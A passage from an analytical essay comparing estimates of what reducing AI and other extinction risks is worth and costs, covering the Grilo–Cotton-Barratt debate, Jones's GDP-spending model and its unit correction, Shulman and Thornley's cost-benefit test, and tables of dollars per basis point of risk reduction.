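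The model also lowers the cost-effectiveness of all non-AI work by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes it pointless. That figure came from asking several people informally. A reader objected that the fund still gave 46% of its money to animal welfare. The team replied that even a 90% discount wouldn't shift much more to AI, because backing long shots still depends on the donor's attitude to risk, and because each extra dollar given to a fund does less good than the last.

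### Grilo's argument and the replies

Vasco Grilo, who comments often on these estimates, questions whether preventing extinction secures much of the far future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* sets out the usual calculation, which combines the median cost he had collected, about $460 million per basis point, with an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives. The result is 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar.

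This assumes that lowering near-term extinction risk raises the chance of every later future in proportion, including the most valuable ones. Grilo thinks the probability would instead move mostly to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. He compares it with a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars.

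He illustrates this with an exponential decay. If the added probability halves with every extra 10 billion lives, a future of 10^14 lives requires 10,000 halvings, and its added probability is about 10^-3,010. The calculation is correct, but the assumed rate of decay determines the result. Thorstad's constant risk leads to a decay like this, but the decay nearly stops if the danger is temporary.

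Owen Cotton-Barratt replied by imagining a new 1% risk that the universe ends immediately, with nothing else changed. Removing that risk raises the expected value of the future by 1%, so if the future is astronomically valuable, removing the risk is too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to claim that near-term extinction risk is astronomically small, that real risks differ from this one in some important way, or that the future isn't so valuable.

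Grilo accepted the example and chose the second option. He argued that a risk becomes harder to remove as its duration shrinks and the stakes grow, until removing it is practically impossible. Cotton-Barratt replied that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during birth can add decades to that life. He agreed that easy ways to save many lives are rare, but suggested that this is because altruists look for them and use them up, not because a large stake in itself makes a particular danger harder to remove.

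Dan Keys made a similar point by imagining many civilisations as advanced as ours. Some will narrowly escape extinction and become enormously valuable, while others much like them will go extinct through bad luck. He argued that saving one at random is therefore worth an enormous amount, unless such civilisations are vanishingly rare. Grilo replied that they are vanishingly rare.

That is a very strong claim. If preventing extinction saves the 8 billion people now alive, the far future adds less than that only if the chance of prevention leading to Grilo's 1.4 × 10^52 lives is below about 6 in 10^43. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence. Another commenter, Fin, thought the effect could be positive or negative. Someone stranded on a desert island who survives a dangerous week on a raft may go on to live a full life, but a safer rescue that takes two months could permanently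 damage their health. Similarly, some ways of preventing extinction might close off the best futures.

Grilo's better evidence is that he knows of no intervention with a measured effect on wellbeing that lasts more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt suggested saving species, which can stay saved indefinitely, but said that we are poor at measuring such long effects. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* also found that uncertainty grows with time, and that a careful forecaster may therefore give less weight to estimates about the distant future. This evidence supports a large discount on claims about the far future, but not one of 40 orders of magnitude.

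Grilo also argues, regardless of how the probability decays, that even if preventing extinction is astronomically valuable, it needn't be astronomically better than global health or animal welfare, because those also affect the long-term future. If malaria nets change extinction risk by a thousandth as much per dollar as AI safety does, for better or worse, the size of the future cancels out and the two differ by a factor of a thousand.

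## Cost-benefit estimates for governments and whole economies

When a government funds work to reduce extinction risk, its officials usually ask whether its citizens gain more than they pay in taxes, not whether the money would save more lives if spent on bed nets. Regulators have long applied this test to road safety and air pollution. Economists and philosophers have recently applied it to AI, and their results imply that reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to the United States alone.

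### The value of a statistical life

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Their value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. This figure is based on what they would pay to avoid a small risk, not what they would pay to avoid certain death.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life either by surveying people or by observing their choices, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

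The figure turns a probability into a budget:

**most worth paying per person = value of a statistical life × fall in the chance of death**

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is 5–6% of GDP a year. Each basis point of risk avoided is worth $1,000 per person, or $330 billion for a population of 330 million.

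This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the risks from which economists infer the figure. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones allows for that by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption reduces well-being more than the one before.

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the formula values avoiding a 0.3% risk at $30,000 a person, about nine times what Americans gave up, and Jones himself doubts that 4% was the right amount.

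### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, after ten years. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life. The best plan is to spend until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, which gives

**share spent ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life**

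Jones offers 1.8% of GDP as a rough lower bound on what to spend on reducing the risk. This is the product of a 1% risk, a responsiveness of 0.01 and the value of a life in years of consumption. Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year.

For the full calculation, he needs a curve that links money to risk. He assumes that spending can remove only part of the danger, and that each further year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. With his baseline numbers, the curve is

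**risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)**

Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending two years' GDP lowers it to 0.625%. At a GDP of about $30 trillion, the first basis point costs about $870 billion, and the average cost over the first year's GDP is $1.2 trillion per basis point.

Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP, about $4.7 trillion, every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He then varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, with a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

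These figures all exclude people not yet born. In a variant, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which raises the recommended share from 15.8% to 29.5%. He notes that how much to count future people is a complicated philosophical question, and he does not model later generations.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

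Jones's recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years conflicts with the value of life his model uses. The spending totals 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It would reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Jones calculates elsewhere in the paper that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet he recommends spending 158% of a year's GDP to remove two-thirds of it.

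The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones adds up all ten years of spending to work out how far the risk falls, but compares the value of life with a single year's consumption to work out what the spending costs. This makes the benefits look ten times larger relative to the costs than they are. The uncorrected equations reproduce his published results exactly, so it is possible to correct the units and solve them again.

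| Assumption changed | Jones's share of GDP per year | Share after correcting the units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, not 50% | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
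| One future generation counts | 29.5% | about 5% |

Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect in these equations as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% is therefore correct for a starting risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for 5%, the median forecast among AI researchers. Below a risk of about 2.4%, his baseline assumptions justify no spending. The share of his simulation runs in which some spending is justified would fall from two in three to roughly one in six, or to about half if the risk could be as high as 10%.

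This undermines the paper's striking claim that even a sceptic should want to spend heavily. In slides from August 2025, Jones used the same calibration and called spending about $100 billion a year easy to justify. In January 2026 he told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability warrants actions that are "economically large and meaningful". On his curve, $100 billion removes about an eighth of a basis point of risk, worth some $38 billion to Americans. He may still be right, but only if safety work is much cheaper than the curve assumes.

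### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley start from particular programmes instead of a share of GDP. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

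They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 of every 9 people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
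3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% annual discount rate reduces the value to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by 60%, and about four-fifths of the benefits go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction in risk. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, a reduction of that size is worth $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

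The $400 billion figure is rounded up from a total of about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Nearly $300 billion would go to defences against pandemics, including vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. The test is therefore much more informative about pandemic spending than about AI spending.

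The pandemic spending can also be justified from the record of past pandemics, whereas no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost.

At the most cautious values, the whole package breaks even if it removes about 6 basis points of risk over the decade, a thirtieth of the starting risk. The $10 billion for AI would break even at 0.15 basis points. These thresholds are low, but Shulman and Thornley's argument for expecting a larger reduction is a thought experiment. They imagine a large set of worlds consistent with present evidence and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

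Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis to longtermist arguments partly because voters would never accept what the longtermist arguments imply. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. They also think a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, since the best projects pass both tests and each project reduces the benefit of the next. For example, suppose safer research halves the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and better detection halves the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe. Either one alone cuts a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

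Some projects, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

### The same method with lower forecasts

A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' much lower risk estimates from the XPT, the 2022 tournament that produced the 0.38% forecast for AI. It estimates how much a 1% relative reduction in risk is worth to the US government, valuing a life at $7 million and discounting at 3% a year. Its author warns that the calculations have not been checked.

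| Extinction by | Forecast risk, all causes | Worth of a 1% relative cut | Size of the cut | Worth per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | $1.9 billion | 0.01 bp | $190 billion |
| 2050 | 0.3% | $34.5 billion | 0.3 bp | $115 billion |
| 2100 | 1% | $27.5 billion | 1 bp | $28 billion |

For AI alone, a 1% cut in the risk by 2100 is worth $10.5 billion. This is also about $28 billion per basis point, because the risk forecast cancels out in the conversion, leaving only the American population, the value of a life and the discount. The last column falls almost sevenfold because the calculation treats every death as if it occurred at the end of the period, so a catastrophe in 2040 counts for far less under the 2100 deadline than under the 2050 one.

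### Why governments' figures are so high

| Estimate | What a basis point is worth to Americans | What the estimate assumes a basis point costs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | $330 billion | $870 billion for the first |
| Shulman and Thornley, most cautious values | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred values | $160 billion | $8 billion |
| Forum post, extinction by 2050 | $115 billion | not given |
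| Forum post, extinction by 2100 | $28 billion | not given |

Shulman and Thornley's rows refer to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would be worth up to 1.8 times as much, since extinction kills everyone.

The prices in the middle column are based on what the lives at stake are worth to the people living them, the first of NunoSempere's three questions. The American figure of $10 million a life is 2,500 times the $4,000 that a global health donor would use, but it covers only 330 million people instead of 8 billion, which reduces the ratio by a factor of 24. Jones's $330 billion per basis point is therefore about 100 times the donor's $3.2 billion.

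A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* cited this gap to argue against Jones that the same money would save vastly more lives through GiveWell's charities. This is a good objection to using $10 million as a threshold for a donor who values all lives equally. It doesn't refute the case based on taxpayers' own benefit, because their chance of dying hardly changes when their government buys bed nets abroad.

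Eliminating Ord's one-in-six risk at $330 billion per basis point would cost $550 trillion, or 18 years of American GDP, which even a government couldn't pay. Governments, like foundations, therefore need to know which reductions are cheapest.

### From money to risk

Jones does not measure how much risk a dollar removes, and says only that a responsiveness of at least 0.01 seems plausible. In slides he presented in July 2025, the responsiveness is 0.1 and the risk is ten times lower, so their product is still 1.8%. The slides' open questions include what evidence there is that mitigation spending is effective. In his simulations, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk.

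A result from computer security shows how much depends on this input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finding by Gordon and Loeb, that under broad assumptions a firm should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. Jones's curve has the same property if we ignore the growing pain of lost consumption:

**best budget = value of the removable risk × ln z ÷ z**

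Here z is the value of a basis point divided by the cost of the first one. The last part of the formula is never larger than 37%. If z is below 1, the best budget is zero. If z is very large, a small budget removes nearly all the removable risk and further spending is a waste. In Jones's baseline, 50 basis points are removable and each is worth $330 billion, so the removable risk is worth $16.5 trillion.

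| Cost of the first basis point | Best total budget | Share of GDP per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $870 billion (Jones) | 0 | 0 |
| $100 billion | $6 trillion | 2% |
| $10 billion | $1.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| $1 billion | $290 billion | 0.1% |
| $69 million | $29 billion | 0.01% |

At a 1% risk, no assumption about effectiveness justifies spending more than about 2% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% is best only if the first basis point of risk reduction costs between about $20 billion and $260 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figure for AI, $10 billion, is below that range.

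The $69 million in the last row comes from the logarithmic model of the AI safety field with 2,000 people. It is about 12,000 times lower than Jones's figure, and neither model shows which is closer to the truth. The logarithmic model's ideal field of 100,000 people would cost $15 billion a year, or 0.05% of GDP, compared with $2.9 billion a year on Jones's curve. Both budgets are at least six times the $300 million to $450 million a year that 2,000 to 3,000 researchers cost at $150,000 each. If safety research is nearly as effective as people in the field believe, the United States should spend much more on it, but these budgets are still about 20 to 100 times smaller than 1% of GDP.

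The little evidence that exists comes from outside these models. For example, the automated research by Chen and colleagues measured how small AI models behave, not the chance of a catastrophe, which is the quantity on the left of Jones's curve.

An economics index lists three papers that cite the working paper by Jones. Judging by their titles, none of them estimates what safety spending achieves. They seem to concern how firms should price AI, coordination in safety policy, and market beliefs about open models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Jones together with a paper about pacing AI "under uncertain safety productivity", so some economists now treat the return on safety work as a separate uncertainty. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but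 that without cost-benefit analysis there would be no disciplined way to weigh extinction.

Governments can also reduce the risk by restricting or delaying AI, and economists disagree about how much governments should give up to do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would often choose not to build AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction remains. In earlier work that Jones summarises in his slides, a person with mild risk aversion would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 10% annual growth, while a more cautious person would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even the cautious person would accept about 25%, since dying of cancer is no better than dying because of AI. For someone with those preferences, the lives lost through delay also matter, and a price per basis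 point based only on research budgets omits them.

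## All the estimates on one scale

Published estimates of the cost of AI safety work run from about $1 million to $30 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Estimates of the risk reduction from one career run from 0.01 to 286 microdooms. Both ranges span a factor of nearly 30,000.

Another estimate, $4 million to $5 million per basis point, comes from a commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an appeal for the campaign of the politician who wrote New York's law on the most advanced AI models. The post estimated that $85,000 to $105,000 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that a win would lower existential risk by two basis points. On those estimates, the money would buy a reduction of 0.02 basis points. A reader rebuilt the election half of the model but postponed the question of how much one legislator can lower the risk.

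The other figure, $500 million per basis point, is a rough standard with which a team at Rethink Priorities compared new projects in 2022. *Scalable longtermist projects*, which introduces those comparisons, says the standard predates the fall in funding at the end of that year and is probably outdated. Less money funds fewer projects, so the current standard should be fewer dollars per basis point.

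The table lists costs and prices together, from cheapest to most expensive. A "price" is what somebody would pay, or thinks a funder should pay. I convert careers to dollars at $150,000 per researcher-year, except for NunoSempere's benchmark, where I use his range of $70,000 to $150,000 and the mean effect per dollar. Brackets give the career length in each conversion. I used 40 years where the source gives none.

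| Estimate | Kind | Assumed risk | Microdooms per researcher-year | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to slow AI, forum comment (2023) | Cost, marginal | 90% | | $1 million |
| Pareto model, mean (2023) | Cost, average | above 20% | 7.2 (40 years) | $2.1 million |
| *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) | Cost, marginal | not stated | | $4–5 million |
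| NunoSempere, budget floor (2026) | Price | 7–30% | | $5.4 million |
| NunoSempere, research benchmark (2026) | Cost, average | not needed | 1.4 (3–7 years) | $7.4 million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case (2026) | Cost, average | not stated | 2 (5 years) | $7.5 million |
| Logarithmic model, 350 people (2023) | Cost, marginal | above 20% | 1.2 (40 years) | $12 million |
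| Stein-Perlman (2021) | Price | not stated | | $50 million |
| Linear model (2023) | Cost, marginal | above 20% | 0.26 (40 years) | $58 million |
| Taylor, with 1,000 researchers (2022) | Cost, average | 10% | 0.25 (40 years) | $60 million |
| Logarithmic model, 2,000 people | Cost, marginal | above 20% | 0.22 (40 years) | $69 million |
| Hassan, corrected risk (2026) | Cost, marginal | 25% | 0.17 (3.6 years) | $88 million |
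| Zhang's first three tiers (2021) | Price | not stated | | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities' AI megaproject, as an absolute cut (2023) | Cost, whole project | not needed | | $133–333 million |
| Skade (2021) | Price | 10% | | $154 million |
| Lifland, from 80,000 Hours (2022) | Cost, marginal | 10% | | $300 million |
| Rethink Priorities' bar (2022) | Price | not stated | | $500 million |
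| Habryka (2021), SoGive (2023) | Price | not stated | | $1 billion |
| Hassan, published inputs (2026) | Cost, marginal | 0.75% | 0.005 (3.6 years) | $2.9 billion |
| NunoSempere, mobilisation limit (2026) | Price | 100% | | $3.2 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill on AI (2021) | Cost, marginal | 0.1% | | $10 billion |
| Cotra on pandemic defences (2021) | Cost, marginal | not stated | | $20 billion |
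| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case (2026) | Cost, average | not stated | 0.0005 (20 years) | $30 billion |
| Jones, for Americans only (2025) | Price | 1% | | $330 billion |
| Newberry on the asteroid survey (2021) | Cost, average | 1 in 150 million | | $180 trillion |

The linear model and the median case of the LessWrong estimate both give about 10 microdooms per researcher, but their costs per basis point differ almost eightfold because one assumes a 40-year career and the other a five-year career.

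### Where a 2,700-fold gap comes from

Hassan's published inputs give 0.018 microdooms per career, and the logarithmic model gives 49.6 for a field of 350 people. Both estimates multiply the same factors, so the ratio between them is exactly the product of the ratios between their corresponding factors.

The logarithmic model requires a risk above 20%, so the table uses 25% for it. The model also counts people, while Hassan counts years of work. To convert between them, the table assumes that the 350 people had worked 4.6 years each, the middle of NunoSempere's range, which gives about 1,600 researcher-years. The last two columns show each result after replacing one input with the other model's.

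| Input | Hassan | Logarithmic model | Factor | Hassan's 0.018 becomes | Logarithmic 49.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.75% | 25% | 33 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Relative cut in risk per doubling | 5% | 4.8% | 0.96 | 0.018 | 52 |
| Work done by the field | 15,000 years | 1,600 years | 9.4 | 0.17 | 5.3 |
| Chance the work would not have happened anyway | 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 0.061 | 15 |
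| Newcomer's output, compared with the average | 47% | 100% | 2.1 | 0.039 | 23 |
| How the newcomer counts | 3.6 years of work | one person | 1.3 | 0.023 | 39 |

The six factors multiply to 2,700. On a logarithmic scale, the starting risk accounts for 44% of the gap, the size of the field for 28%, replaceability for 15% and the newcomer's output for 10%.

The largest of these was a mistake, and correcting it shrinks the gap to 81-fold. Much of the next largest comes from the field's growth since 2023. For a field of 2,000 people, the logarithmic model gives 14 times Hassan's corrected figure, or about four times if 70% of a newcomer's work would have happened anyway.

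Hassan's discount for beginners explains a factor of two of that remaining factor of four. The other factor of two arises because 15,000 researcher-years shared among 2,000 people is 7.5 years each, roughly twice the career length he expects.

The arithmetic therefore explains the whole difference between the two models, but they agree on the cut in risk per doubling, the one input for which neither has data. NunoSempere's guess that the field has reduced risk by 0.01% to 2% so far implies a much smaller cut. On a logarithmic curve that reaches those totals at 2,000 people, the next career averts between 0.007 and 1.3 microdooms, compared with 8.7 in the original model. That 200-fold range is far wider than the fourfold gap left between the two models.

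The full range runs from 0.01, the low case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, to 286, the Pareto model's mean, which is an average effect.

Talent could also matter much more than Hassan's twofold discount suggests. In the Pareto model, someone at the 90th percentile averts 19 times as much risk as someone at the 10th.

### Facts, definitions and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and a few of those facts could be checked. Anyone with enough patience could count the people in the field. Replaceability could also be studied. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants whom a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, to see whether the accepted ones did better. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected.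 The programmes that mention the question ask their own participants to answer it.

The starting risk is also a factual question, but nobody can check the answer in time to use it. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That matches Samotsvety's 25%, although people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than most. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers extinction alone, so part of the 66-fold difference comes from the different definitions.

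Other differences in definition can change the estimates just as much. Using an average effect in place of a marginal one changes the logarithmic model's results six- to eightfold. Confusing absolute with relative risk reductions changes Lifland's figure tenfold and, at a 5% risk, the megaproject's twentyfold. "Field size" can mean today's headcount, all the work done so far, or the number of people who will be working on the problem when it becomes urgent.

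The last of these meanings appears in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, which introduced an earlier calculator on the Global Priorities Project website. Users enter the total risk, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert, and how large the community will be when developers build the dangerous systems. A reader objected that people working now are worth more than those who join near the end. One of the calculator's makers agreed that the calculator leaves this out, but guessed that including it would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

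The prices depend on value judgments, but the microdooms and costs do not. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* had calculated two of these prices in an 80,000 Hours newsletter. By those calculations, removing one percentage point of risk would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities at any cost below $234 billion, and would pass a government's cost-benefit test at any cost below $16.5 trillion. These limits equal $2.3 billion and $165 billion per basis point.

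Most of that 70-fold difference comes from different assumptions about whose lives count and how much a funder would pay to save one, so two people who agreed on every fact about AI could still differ this much on the value of a basis point of risk reduction.

### Estimates that copy other estimates

Many of the prices between $100 million and $1 billion trace back to Zhang, so they show less independent agreement than their number suggests. Kwa's private price list, Lifland's cost per life and SoGive's $1 billion all draw on his figures. The commenter who praised the Bores estimate compared it with a $100 million bar for a "good bet", which matches Zhang's lowest tier, and with a willingness to pay of $3.5 billion, which matches Khorton's calculation.

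Rethink Priorities' $500 million also falls within Zhang's range. Zhang was one of the colleagues who commented on the introduction to those project studies. Another forum member estimated that cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost under $10 billion, or under $1 billion per basis point. The member said one reason was that Zhang was well informed, and added that their own estimates were consistent with this.

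Habryka, Skade, Stein-Perlman and a friend of Zhang's used other methods to reach their prices, but they all answered in the same thread or in conversation with Zhang.

The cost estimates are not independent of each other either. Hassan's 5% per doubling comes from a comment on Taylor's post, and the logarithmic, linear and Pareto models have the same author and use the same headcount.

An estimate of the field's headcount could spread in the same way. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* takes its figure of about 2,000 from several conversations in which people gave similar numbers. They may each have counted, or they may all have heard the same number. The figure does fit the rougher estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 built up from the 2025 staff count, which is somewhat reassuring.

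All the AI costs in the table depend on about ten separate guesses at how much risk a given amount of work removes. They include Taylor's 10% chance of success for the whole field, the commenter's 5–10% per doubling, 80,000 Hours' 1% for $100 million a year, and the two basis points for a Bores victory. None is based on a measurement, and nearly all come from people who read the same forum. The Global Priorities Project expected its calculator's answers to be right only to "within a few orders of magnitude".

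### Which costs clear which bars

A project clears a bar if its cost per basis point is below the bar's price. The table uses four bars: NunoSempere's floor, Zhang's lowest tier, the $1 billion that Habryka and SoGive proposed, and the $3.2 billion above which global health is the better choice for a donor who counts only people now alive.

| Cost per basis point | $5.4 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $3.2 billion |
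|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores donation, $4–5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NunoSempere's benchmark, $7.4 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithmic model with 2,000 people, $69 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hassan, corrected risk, $88 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rethink Priorities' megaproject, $133–333 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lifland, $300 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
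| Hassan, published inputs, $2.9 billion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Greaves and MacAskill on AI, $10 billion | No | No | No | No |
| LessWrong estimate, low case, $30 billion | No | No | No | No |

Two published costs for AI safety work therefore fail every bar, but both are deliberately pessimistic and would still pass the American cost-benefit test at $165 billion. Every estimate its author offered as a best guess clears at least the $1 billion bar.

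Clearing the lower bars is weak evidence that a project is cost-effective, because those bars were partly based on what their proposers thought projects cost. Zhang's $100 million came from a project he favoured, so a similar project will pass almost automatically. The $3.2 billion bar is a better test because it is based on GiveWell's cost per life and the world's population, which don't depend on opinions of AI safety research.

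Even that test depends on a guess about how much risk the field has removed. The middle of NunoSempere's ranges puts the field's spending so far at about $810 million. If returns are logarithmic and that spending removed two percentage points of risk, the next basis point costs about $31 million and clears every bar but the floor. If it removed only 0.01 percentage points, the next basis point costs about $6 billion and clears none of the four bars.

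*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* proposes a threshold for people choosing a career, measured in probability instead of dollars. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a great deal of influence over the future. Someone whose chance of averting catastrophe through AI safety is much lower than one in 10 billion can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. One in 10 billion is 0.0001 microdooms, and the lowest published career estimate, 0.01, is 100 times higher. But the threshold is an average over everyone alive, so a student who could do other useful research should compare AI safety with that research instead.
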